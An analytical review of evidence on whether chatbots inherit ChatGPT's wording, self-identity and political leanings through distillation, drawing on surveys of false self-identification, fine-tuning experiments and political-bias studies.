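When a model has resembled ChatGPT from the start, it is harder to rule out shared web text as the cause. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes infini-gram, a search engine that counts how often a phrase occurs in a very large body of text. It can show whether a supposedly telltale phrase was already common in the training data. But as Desai and colleagues point out, outsiders can't run it on the hidden data of frontier models.

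The possible teachers may also have been trained on one another's outputs. Rawat and colleagues found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B resembled R1 more closely than its preview version had. R1 came out between the two versions, which is consistent with QwQ-32B having been trained on its outputs, but the researchers call the result preliminary because the possible teachers are probably linked by chains of earlier training.

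A model that doesn't sound like a proprietary chatbot may still have been trained on its outputs, because developers can remove the inherited phrasing. *Antislop* (Paech et al., 2026) identified phrases that models use over 1,000 times as often as people do. Its training method removed 90% of such patterns without lowering scores on MMLU or school mathematics. A developer could use it to hide much of the teacher model's wording while keeping whatever skill the student model had gained.

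## Inherited identity and assistant persona

A language model has no built-in record of who made it. When a user asks, it predicts an answer the way it predicts any other text. Three features of its training data can lead it to name the wrong company.

The simplest explanation for an inherited identity is that the teacher's name appears in the training answers. Some users asked ChatGPT what it was, and it replied that it was a language model made by OpenAI. A student model trained on those conversations learns to give the same reply to the same question. The wording hardly varies, so the student probably needs few examples to learn it, as with a stock refusal.

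Often, nothing in a model's training data corrects an inherited name. The pretraining text usually predates the model's release and contains little or nothing about it. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, mainly blame developers for not supplying the right name during fine-tuning.

Web text associates AI assistants with ChatGPT. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT in the pretraining text of the open model OLMo-3, and 65,831 of DeepSeek. A model trained on such text may identify itself as an OpenAI model even if nobody fine-tuned it on ChatGPT's answers. A commenter on *Some models don't identify with their official name*, another 2026 LessWrong post, reports that some models pretrained on text from before 2022, and then fine-tuned without being given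 a name, identify themselves as Siri or Alexa instead.

### Spark, Grok and DeepSeek-V3

iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company, launched its chatbot Spark on 6 May 2023. According to TechNode's *iFlytek unveils large language model, claims it outperforms ChatGPT* (2023), its chairman said that Spark already beat ChatGPT at writing text, answering questions and mathematics. Four days later a user of the Chinese forum V2EX started a thread titled *科大讯飞的星火,貌似用的是微软的 API* (2023), or "iFlytek's Spark seems to use Microsoft's API". In the posted answer, Spark described its API as built on Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that sells access to OpenAI's models.

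Li, Zhuang and colleagues describe another exchange in which Spark appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and sent the user to an OpenAI page for programmers. Some people suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under a new name. iFlytek denied this and said that models trained on the same widely used datasets, some of which contain OpenAI links, can give similar answers. iFlytek had fixed the problem by the time the researchers tested Spark.

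In December 2023, Grok refused a request by citing "OpenAI's use case policy", The Hindu reported, though it did not identify itself as an OpenAI model. In a statement printed by the Daily Dot, xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed ChatGPT text on the web, called the problem very rare, promised to remove it from later versions and said that xAI had used no OpenAI code.

DeepSeek-V3 called itself ChatGPT in December 2024. In TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubted that accidental training on ChatGPT's outputs would necessarily reproduce OpenAI's customised messages, and said the behaviour would be unsurprising if DeepSeek had partly distilled OpenAI's models. A month later OpenAI suggested, without disclosing specific evidence, that DeepSeek had copied ChatGPT, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT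 to make new AI chatbot?* (2025). DeepSeek's later explanation, like xAI's, was that its web data contained answers by OpenAI's models.

All three companies therefore blamed text they had collected incidentally. That explanation is weakest for Spark, which came out when ChatGPT was five months old and its typical phrases had only just begun to spread across the web. However, links to OpenAI's developer pages had been online for longer, so the link in Spark's answer can be explained without ChatGPT text. By late 2024, DeepSeek could hardly have collected a large sample of the web without including ChatGPT's answers.

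### How many models give the wrong name

Researchers have since counted false names across many models. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 41 commercial models in January 2026. The LessWrong survey, from March, asked 102 models plain questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese, about 56 times each.

| Survey | Models tested | Models giving a false identity | Share |
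|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024 | 27 | 7 | 26% |
| Zheng, Wu and colleagues, January 2026 | 41 | 11 | 27% |
| *Some models don't identify with their official name*, March 2026 | 102 | 38 | 37% |

The rise in the last row may not be a trend, because the surveys used different criteria. Zheng, Wu and colleagues required a model to name another developer, so an OpenAI model that named an older OpenAI model did not count. The March survey counted a model if even one of its replies named another model.

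Of the 11 models in the January survey, five named OpenAI as their developer, more than named any other company. Six never correctly named their developer over repeated attempts. Three others did when challenged, and the last two gave mixed answers.

In the March survey, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave a false name 77% of the time, Kimi K2.5 39% and DeepSeek V3 16%. Kimi introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one question in Chinese and named DeepSeek as its developer in reply to another.

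Li, Zhuang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the models' answers. Models that gave a false name wrote quite differently from the models they named, and the researchers concluded that the names were hallucinations rather than signs of copying. The difference in writing is good evidence that the models were not relabelled versions of ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence against distillation. A model trained on some of ChatGPT's answers would still be shaped by its own base model and other training data, so it would not write exactly like ChatGPT.

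In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treated a model's false claims about its identity as signs of distillation. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers about their identity, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. To test for distillation a second way, the study also had a model judge rate how closely each model's answers to ordinary requests resembled GPT-4o's, from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and GLM-4-Plus 4.05, compared with 3.74 for Claude and 3.72 for Doubao.

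The agreement between the two measures makes it more likely that the first three models learnt from a lot of OpenAI text. It can't show whether the developers bought that text or found it on the web, since either would raise both scores. The measures point to different sources for Qwen-Max, which often named Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gave answers closer to GPT-4o's than any other model from outside OpenAI did.

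### A false name as evidence of distillation

The 2026 experiment in *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* shows how much a false name can reveal when the training data is known. The researchers took 1,000 everyday requests from a dataset with human-written answers and had several chatbots answer the same requests. They removed every example that mentioned a model or an AI company, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of each student model on each set of answers. They asked each fine-tuned copy 22 questions about its identity, putting each question to it eight times.

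For the base model OLMo-3-32B, the results they reported include:

| Author of the training answers | Student named GPT | Student named Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| People | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 54.0% |

None of the training answers contained a name. The researchers think the base model had already learnt from the web how each chatbot writes and what it calls itself, so training it to write like Claude made it more likely to answer with Claude's name. They tested this on three instruction-tuned models by having GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Claude's answers in broken "caveman" English without formatting. The effect almost disappeared in two of the models, but in DeepSeek-V3.1 it fell from 66 percentage points to 28, so something in the content also mattered there.

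Other results fit this explanation. Training on GPT-5.5's answers had little effect on OLMo-3, perhaps because GPT-5.5's style has moved away from the ChatGPT prose common in the pretraining data. Students also tended to name older, more famous models from the teacher's family rather than the teacher itself.

These figures allow a rough calculation of how much a false name is worth as evidence. Let *D* mean that a developer fine-tuned a model on a chatbot's answers, and *N* that the model gives that chatbot's name. By Bayes' rule,

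$$\frac{P(D \mid N)}{P(\text{not } D \mid N)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(N \mid D)}{P(N \mid \text{not } D)}$$

The name multiplies the odds by the last fraction, which is 70.5/45.5 (about 1.5) for GPT-4o and 52.8/2.8 (about 19) for Claude Sonnet 4. If distillation seemed as likely as not beforehand, one answer naming GPT would raise its probability to 61%, and one naming Claude would raise it to 95%.

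The second figure is too high for real products because it comes from one base model and one training run, and finished models have had a lot of other training. Claude also tends to call itself DeepSeek in Chinese, so a rarer name can appear for reasons that nobody outside the company can check. But the contrast between the two names is probably real. ChatGPT is the most common wrong answer, so DeepSeek-V3 calling itself ChatGPT is weak evidence against DeepSeek. Kimi calling itself Claude is stronger evidence, especially since later Kimi models also write more like Claude.

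Khlaaf's argument looks weaker because OLMo-3 named GPT in a quarter of its answers before any instruction tuning, so a model can pick up OpenAI's identity from pretraining alone. Even when fine-tuning is the cause, the name does not show intent, because a developer may have downloaded a public dataset without knowing which chatbot wrote it.

### How easily a developer can replace the name

A developer who wants the right name can add examples of the model giving it. Lee and colleagues compared base models with the versions their makers had tuned as assistants. The scores are the share of answers in which a model falsely identified itself as another one, in a test designed to provoke such mistakes:

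| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

The paper concludes that base models show a higher degree of distillation than tuned ones. This can't be right as a statement about their history, because developers make a tuned model by training a base model further. Tuning removed the false name, but the tuned model's history still includes everything the base model learnt from.

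Further training doesn't have this effect unless it deals with identity. R1, which DeepSeek trained from V3's base model, scored 0.29 on the same test, against 0.25 for V3. Lee and colleagues suggest that R1 had little extra training on its identity.

Correcting the name with a hidden instruction at the start of each conversation is even easier, since it needs no training. The March survey left out 25 models because every available provider inserted hidden instructions. A correct name is therefore very poor evidence that a model did not learn from a rival, and a survey of names will mostly identify models whose developers did not correct them.

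### ChatGPT as the default assistant

A model's persona includes its name and how it describes its nature and feelings. Some writers argue that ChatGPT's persona became the pattern for later assistants, including those whose developers never trained on its answers.

A base model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. The blog post *Janus' Simulators* describes ChatGPT as a simulator of this kind that was rewarded until it played only one character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On this view, ChatGPT will say that it is a machine learning model if it is rewarded for saying so, whether or not it has any insight into what it is.

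In *the void* (2025), the writer nostalgebraist discussed where the assistant character came from. One reader took the essay's core point to be that developers specified the assistant in very little detail, and that models filled in the rest partly from what people say about language models. In reply, nostalgebraist wrote that most of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants were either early human choices, perhaps thoughtless ones, or the models' attempts to supply missing details. On this view, even the assistant's habit of describing itself as a next-token predictor was a human choice.

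Models had mainly science fiction and products such as Siri to draw on for those details until ChatGPT produced millions of real conversations. *Some models don't identify with their official name* says that nearly all early models identified as ChatGPT because they had no other evidence of what a real AI assistant was like. *LLMs roleplay characters* generalises this idea as the "persona selection model", in which later training selects among characters that the base model has already learnt to play.

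The best evidence for ChatGPT's special place is the second row of the OLMo-3 results. The researchers fine-tuned that copy on answers written by people, with no names in them. It then named some model in 62.5% of its answers, up from 50.0%, and GPT's share of those names rose from 51.1% to 72.7%. Teaching OLMo-3 to answer requests was therefore enough to make it name GPT in particular more often. GPT was also the most common name for every one of the nine base models tested except Pythia, whose pretraining data is older than ChatGPT.

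Llama-3-8B, another base model, produced a reply to a user saying that a team at OpenAI had created it. In the Hugging Face discussion *Llama-3-8B thinks it is built by OpenAI*, one person suspected that Meta had put ShareGPT conversations into the pretraining data, and another pointed to the many ChatGPT conversations on sites such as Reddit. Either source would have exposed the model to the ChatGPT persona.

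*What is the base model simulation of human-AI assistant* prompted DeepSeek's V3.1 base model with a single line introducing a conversation between a human and GPT-5, Claude-5 or Grok-5, none of which it could have seen, and collected 50 continuations for each. Some contained ChatGPT's stock phrases. The imagined GPT-5 said that as an AI language model it had no feelings, and an invented character called Prometheus began an answer with "As a large language model".

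The same experiment supplies an objection, because many of the characters were nothing like ChatGPT. One GPT-5 gave curt answers and said it was conscious, another said it could fully simulate human emotions, and a Grok played a frightened servant to a bullying master. ChatGPT's manner clearly wasn't the only one available, but it may still have been the most common, since the author picked out the most striking conversations and didn't count how often each kind appeared.

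Another objection is that a detailed description can displace the default. A reader of *the void* suggested that Claude might seem more coherent than other assistants because Anthropic trains it for consistency with a long list of traits. nostalgebraist largely agreed, calling the method the right basic approach. The default would then matter most where a developer doesn't describe the character, which was mostly the case with the early imitation models. The reader added that a model's eventual character may still differ from the one its developer described.

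Assistants may also resemble ChatGPT for reasons other than training on its text. Anthropic's researchers proposed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Companies that want polite, useful products and hire people to rank answers could arrive at similar characters independently. The base-model results are hard to explain this way because no one had yet tuned those models as assistants, but both causes could easily shape the manner of finished products.

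Base models also seem to default to the ChatGPT identity less often as newer pretraining data includes more assistants. Among the nine base models, Claude's share of the names began to grow with OLMo-3. Two Qwen3.5 base models often called themselves Qwen, which suggests that Alibaba had put its own identity data into pretraining.

A model can take on another assistant's name without adopting its opinions. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that after one round of training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-397B called itself Claude 40.3% of the time, up from 0.6%. The researchers then asked the retrained model 20 sensitive questions about China, five times each. It asserted Beijing's position much more often than Claude, which almost never did, and it called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject.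 Alibaba had probably already trained this model on how to answer such questions, so a base model might have adopted more of Claude's views.

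## Political and value orientations shared by ChatGPT and its imitators

Most chatbots give left-leaning answers to political questions, and ChatGPT did so before most of the others existed. Later developers may therefore have copied its political leaning along with its habits of writing lists and apologizing. But chatbots are also trained on similar web text, with similar methods and safety goals, and any of these could produce the same leaning without copying.

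### The shared leaning

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) ran 11 political orientation tests ten times each on 24 chatbots, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. In one of the tests, the Political Compass, respondents rate how far they agree with 62 statements, such as that sex outside marriage is usually immoral. Their answers are converted into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 (left or libertarian, respectively) to 10. The chatbots averaged −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social one. Most of the other tests also put them left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most as centrists for reasons Rozado could not explain.

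OpenAI's own models fit the pattern. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) ran the Political Compass 100 times on each model, and both landed in the libertarian left. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) gives scores of −8.38 and −8.10 for GPT-4.1. These scores come from the probabilities of the first answer token rather than from written answers, so they are not directly comparable with Rozado's averages, which are far less extreme.

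The chatbots differed a lot in how often they answered. GPT-4 gave no usable answer on 33% of attempts, mostly because it claimed to have no political preferences. A Mistral model fine-tuned on OpenHermes gave no usable answer on less than 1%. The OpenHermes data came mostly from GPT-4 but did not include the refusals, so the Mistral model did not learn to avoid politics.

### The dispute over political tests

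*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) objects to measuring politics this way. According to Rozado, it argues that a model's answers vary when the same or a similar question is repeated, and that the tests force the model to choose from a fixed list. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) notes that just swapping the order of "agree" and "disagree" in a prompt can change the answer.

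Rozado replied that when he repeated his tests, a chatbot's score on each one typically varied by only 6.7% of its average, even though he had wrapped the questions in randomly chosen instructions. The scores would have varied more if the answers were unstable. He conceded the other objection, that few people ask a chatbot to pick an answer from a list, and recommended studying longer, open-ended answers.

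His reply deals with random variation, but a test can also be consistently wrong. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared the Political Compass with items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used and documented for decades. They put 89 statements from the two sources to 11 models in 30 different wordings and collected 88,110 answers, most of them in free text. For each side *d*, left or right, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed with its statements from the share that agreed:

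$$B_d = P_{\text{agree},d} - P_{\text{disagree},d}, \qquad \text{Bias} = \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

The score ranges from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agreed with everything would score 0, which helps keep chatbots' tendency to agree from skewing the result. GPT-3.5, for instance, agreed both that people who refuse work should not expect society's support and that the government should do more to provide for everyone. The Political Compass exaggerated GPT-3.5's leaning compared with the survey items, but no model scored clearly on the right on either measure.

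Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, then took up his own recommendation. He had chatbots write policy proposals and comments on public figures, and measured three things in the text:

- whether it used two-word phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", or of Republicans, such as "balanced budget"
- whether GPT-4o mini judged the proposals to be left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning
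- whether GPT-4o mini found the comments more positive about left-wing or right-wing figures, 290 of them in all.

Rozado added three of the older tests as a fourth measure. Every chatbot used more Democratic than Republican phrases and made mainly left-leaning proposals. This is good evidence that multiple-choice tests did not create the leaning. It is weaker evidence of the leaning's size, because Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, as Rozado notes, and because the judge model belongs to one of the model families being tested.

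The size of the political lean is also uncertain for newer models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) again places the larger instruction-tuned models mostly in the libertarian left, but describes this as a tendency among models that engage reliably with the statements, not as proof that each model has a stable preference.

### PoliticsBench and Grok

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, replaced questionnaires with role-play. They put eight chatbots, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, through 20 scenarios about matters such as a surveillance scheme or a minimum wage. Each scenario raised the pressure to take a side over four stages. Three judge models scored every answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five of them counted as liberal and five as conservative. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is a model's score on trait *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the trait's weight, positive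 for liberal traits and negative for conservative ones, the overall score is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,(s_i - 10)$$

In the summary of results, seven of the models scored between about 25 and 39 on a scale from −100 (fully right) to 100 (fully left).

Grok was the exception, but the paper gives three different figures for it. The text gives −22.7 and, a sentence later, −7.81, which also appears in the summary table. A table of traits gives −17.84. Only this last figure can be checked, and it matches the result of combining Grok's ten trait scores with the published weights. −7.81 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Grok is therefore clearly to the right of the other seven, but the evidence that it is right of centre is weak.

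The scale's centre is doubtful, because a deliberately balanced answer scored 15.5 when Khetan and Khetan tested the judges with it. The other chatbots were therefore closer to balance than their scores suggest. The liberal traits include "nuanced pragmatism" and the conservative traits include "moral certainty", so a chatbot that habitually weighs both sides scores further left for its manner alone. For Claude, nuanced pragmatism contributes 6.8 of the 27.6 points in the trait table. A student model that copied only ChatGPT's even-handed style could therefore look as if it had copied ChatGPT's politics.

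Grok's relative position was the same in a much larger comparison. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put survey questions, bills and court cases to 43 models and found that xAI's models were the most conservative on average. xAI had accidentally trained an early Grok on some of ChatGPT's answers, but that evidently did not determine the politics of later versions.

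### The percolation hypothesis

Rozado offered a possible explanation for the political leaning that chatbots share. ChatGPT was the first to become widely popular, and other developers fine-tuned their models on text it had written, so its preferences may have "percolated" into those models. He doubted that this was the full explanation, writing that it would be surprising if every chatbot in his survey had learnt from ChatGPT's text, or if that text had enough influence to determine each one's politics.

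Fine-tuning can change a model's politics, as the hypothesis requires. Rozado fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on 7.6 million tokens from left-leaning magazines, books and synthetic answers, and another on 6.8 million tokens from right-leaning ones. Each copy moved in the intended direction on the tests. Both datasets were about a twentieth the size of the largest Berkeley imitation dataset. The effect can also spread from one kind of issue to another. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a version of GPT-4.1 labelled "Econ-Right" moved from −8.38 to −4.00 on the economic scale of the Political Compass, and from −8.10 to −6.62 on the social scale.

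It is less clear whether ordinary chatbot conversations have such an effect. Zephyr should be a good test case, because ChatGPT wrote both sides of the dialogues that Hugging Face used to fine-tune it. In Rozado's 2025 ranking of 20 chatbots from least to most biased, Zephyr came fifth and GPT-3.5 Turbo came tenth. Zephyr might have inherited only part of ChatGPT's leaning, so this result does not rule out an effect. But the two most biased chatbots were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, which are not considered imitation models, so a chatbot can apparently develop a strong leaning without extensive training on ChatGPT's text.

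If other chatbots had taken their politics from ChatGPT, they should also tend to agree with it on individual issues, not just share a general tilt to the left. Aldahoul and colleagues compared eight models on eight issues and found that different models departed from the left on different subjects. GPT-4o's answers were close to those of a consistent strong Democrat. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative ones on policing. Among the eight, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini on climate change. These differences are evidence against ChatGPT being the sole source of the models' politics. But the models are commercial products with a lot of other training, so the comparison provides little evidence about a 2023 model with no training beyond ChatGPT's text.

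### Political text in the training data

Percolation also doesn't explain where ChatGPT got its own leaning. It may have come from the web text on which all these models learnt to predict words. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) found that such text can change a model's political leaning when they continued pretraining an older model, RoBERTa, on partisan news and Reddit posts. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved its social score from 2.97 to −3.03, although most of the other shifts were small.

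Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the real datasets behind three open model families. They took large samples, left out subsets of code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
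|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Final part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Dolci SFT | Fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preference training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

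The first row is hard to explain if the leaning comes from ChatGPT. The Pile is older than ChatGPT, yet it has the highest ratio of the four pretraining datasets. OLMo 3's pretraining data mentions ChatGPT tens of millions of times and has a lower ratio. The datasets differ in many other ways, but the web supplied more left-leaning than right-leaning text before any chatbot added to it.

The last two rows do not rule out copying. Little of the fine-tuning data is political, but the political part leans heavily left. Ceron and colleagues classified it by leaning but not by author, so the skew could come from chatbots' answers, people's requests or both. If Vicuna's 70,000 conversations had the same mix, about 1,600 leaned left and 250 leaned right. That may be enough to affect the model, as it was with R1's stock answers, though political answers vary more in subject and wording.

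Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, such as migration, the welfare state and the environment. The stances in the two had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation between the base model and its main pretraining dataset was already 0.92, and it rose only to 0.96 after fine-tuning. They infer that pretraining establishes the match between data and model.

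A correlation over eight issues is weak support for that conclusion. The stances in the pretraining datasets are also nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between datasets. OLMo 3 would probably match RefinedWeb or The Pile almost as well as its own data, so the correlation cannot establish which text shaped the model. For Pythia, whose pretraining data is older than ChatGPT, the correlation was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, because the model gave so many invalid answers.

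Lerner and Yvon avoided questions altogether. They measured how well base and tuned models predict the texts of political parties, using perplexity among other measures. For a text *t* of *L* tokens to which the model gives probability *P*(*t*), it is

$$\text{PPL}(t) = 2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 P(t)}$$

Lower perplexity means a more predictable text. Across political parties, the perplexities of a base model and its tuned version correlated at 0.99, and Lerner and Yvon conclude that instruction tuning hardly affects how fairly a model treats different parties.

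However, their measure is a poor guide to this leaning. They ranked five groups of parties by how well the models predicted each group's manifestos, on a scale where equal treatment would give each group 2 points. Social democrats got 3.0 to 3.3 and nationalists 0.4 to 0.8, but conservatives got 2.4 to 3.1, ahead of socialist and other left parties at 1.5 to 2.2. The models favoured large mainstream parties rather than the left as a whole. A model can also predict a manifesto well without tending to argue for it.

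### The effect of tuning

Studies that ask base and tuned models the same questions mostly find a large difference. In tests by Faulborn and colleagues, base models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families all scored close to zero for political lean, while the tuned versions leaned left. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (2024) found the same contrast in model-written news articles, where only the instruction-tuned models showed a significant political shift.

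Aldahoul and colleagues measured the change against American voters. They took 46 policy questions from a 2022 election survey of 60,000 people, along with questions from its 2024 successor, and put them to the base and tuned versions of three models. A statistical method reduced each set of answers to one number, on which strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about 4 in 2022. Tuning moved all three models to the left:

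| Model | Shift on the 2022 questions | Shift on the 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

On the 2022 questions, the tuned models all scored around −2.75, near the average for strong Democrats. The Llama base model moved least because it was already well to the left, at −1.73. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative positions, but after tuning their answers were about as consistent as those of strongly partisan voters.

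Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the leaning or greatly amplifies it. That is evidence against pretraining as the whole explanation, but it is consistent with percolation, which is itself a theory about tuning data. Three developers' models would converge if all three had trained on ChatGPT's answers, but also if all three had followed similar guidelines or hired people with similar views.

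### Why the studies disagree

Base models are bad at answering questionnaires, and this alone pulls their scores towards the centre. In Rozado's 2024 survey, 42% of their answers were unusable. In a sample of the answers, his automatic classifier agreed with his own reading only 56% of the time, against 93% for chatbots. Suppose a base model's web text would give it a score of −4, but it answers at random three quarters of the time. Random answers average about 0 on these tests, so it would score about −1. Rozado therefore called his finding of neutral base models inconclusive, and acknowledged that pretraining might create a leaning that shows only after tuning, even if the tuning is neutral.

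His later study supports that caution. Base models again scored near the centre on the questionnaires, but they leaned mildly left on the three measures that used free writing. Prompt wording also affects the results. Faulborn and colleagues found that one Llama base model looked moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion but strongly right-wing when the prompt said "please respond".

Aldahoul and colleagues checked for random answers, so these explain less of their result. They excluded a Mistral base model that always chose the first option, and the remaining three gave the same answer at least 85% of the time when the options were swapped. Those three seem to have responded to the content of the questions, yet they did not consistently take one political side. A base model has no fixed persona, so one would expect it to express a mixture of political positions. Tuning replaces that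 mixture with a single assistant persona, whose politics may come from the tuning data or from the views that tend to accompany polite, careful writing on the web.

The statistics also measure different things. A correlation is unaffected by scale. If a base model had the same positions as a chatbot, each a fifth as strong, their correlation would be 1, even though the base model would be near the centre and the chatbot well to the left. Ceron and colleagues and Aldahoul and colleagues can therefore both be right: the pattern of positions can exist before tuning, while tuning supplies most of the distance from the centre. This is the most likely account on the present evidence, and it means that ChatGPT's text explains at most part of the shift during tuning.

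### Alignment goals as a common cause

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that any developer who trains a model to be harmless and honest will produce a left-leaning one. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding prejudice and exclusion, which progressive movements also emphasise. Honesty means following expert consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, where denial is more common on the far right. Developers' guidelines do not ask models to honour loyalty, authority or sacredness, which matter more to conservatives. On this view, chatbots would resemble one another politically even if none were trained on another's outputs, because their developers have similar aims.

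This plausibly explains part of the leaning, especially on social questions. Hagendorff cites an experiment by Fulay and colleagues in which training models to prefer true statements also moved them to the left. But his article is a comment with no experiment of its own, and "inevitability" is too strong a word. A chatbot can be harmless and honest whether it favors high or low taxes, yet the chatbots Rozado tested leaned almost as far left on economic questions as on social ones. In *PoliticsBench*, all eight chatbots supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk, and none supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools. Grok also shows that a developer can sell a working chatbot with different politics.

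The argument also does not rule out inheritance, because an imitator trained on ChatGPT's harmless answers could acquire the political leanings associated with them without adopting any guidelines of its own.

### Moral and cultural values

Moral and cultural values have had less attention in this debate than party politics, but the trait scores in *PoliticsBench* give a rough picture of them. All eight chatbots scored low on deference to authority, between 5.1 and 7.9 out of 20. Seven scored above 14 on egalitarianism, while Grok scored 7.5. Because the test used role-play, these scores may describe the characters the models invented as much as their usual answers.

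Lerner and Yvon review conflicting results on culture. Durmus and colleagues surveyed chatbots in English, Russian, Chinese and Turkish and got Western answers in every language. Helwe and colleagues found that language had a strong influence, but they did not control for wording. A study by Weeber and colleagues is more relevant to imitation. They trained models towards a political leaning in English and found that it carried over to four other languages. A developer who fine-tunes a model on ChatGPT's English answers might therefore also give it ChatGPT's political leaning in languages absent from the fine-tuning data.

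### Comparisons that keep the base model fixed

The cleanest way to test inheritance is to give the same base model different training text. Rozado's 2025 ranking includes an unplanned comparison of this kind, between two chatbots built on the Mixtral 8x7B base model. Mistral's own chatbot ranked seventh least biased, and one by the group Nous ranked eighteenth. Models with the same base can therefore rank far apart, but the ranking does not show which feature of the tuning caused the gap. A wide gap does not necessarily mean that the models had different teachers, since two sizes of Google's Gemma ranked first and sixteenth.

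In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either Alpaca or WildChat, two datasets in which OpenAI's models wrote the answers. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

Training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only one point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These shifts reflected the training data, in which 72.3% of WildChat's relevant examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

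This is the best evidence here that a student inherits its teacher's way of handling political questions, and it fits the pattern of dispositions passing quickly from teacher to student. It also complicates the idea that a single set of politics spread from ChatGPT. Students trained on WildChat's answers, which came from ChatGPT, learned to stay neutral, whereas those trained on Alpaca's, which came from text-davinci-003, learned to agree. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's skew reflects a general agreeableness in synthetic data, and their labels record support for a topic, not a left or right position. The requests in the two datasets also differed, so the teachers may not explain the whole contrast.

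A leaning from this stage could survive later training. Bhatia and colleagues applied three kinds of preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers. They report minimal change with standard datasets, whose paired answers differ mainly in style. "Minimal" understates the effect, since one method raised support on climate change by 27 points, but no change in their main comparison was as large as WildChat's initial effect.

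None of these studies compares the effects of training the same base model on answers written by people and on answers written by ChatGPT. Human-written data is available, since volunteers wrote the conversations in the OpenAssistant dataset and Databricks employees wrote Dolly's. But OpenAssistant also differs from Alpaca and ShareGPT in its requests, so a decisive test would need both sets of answers to respond to the same requests, as in the experiment on inherited names.

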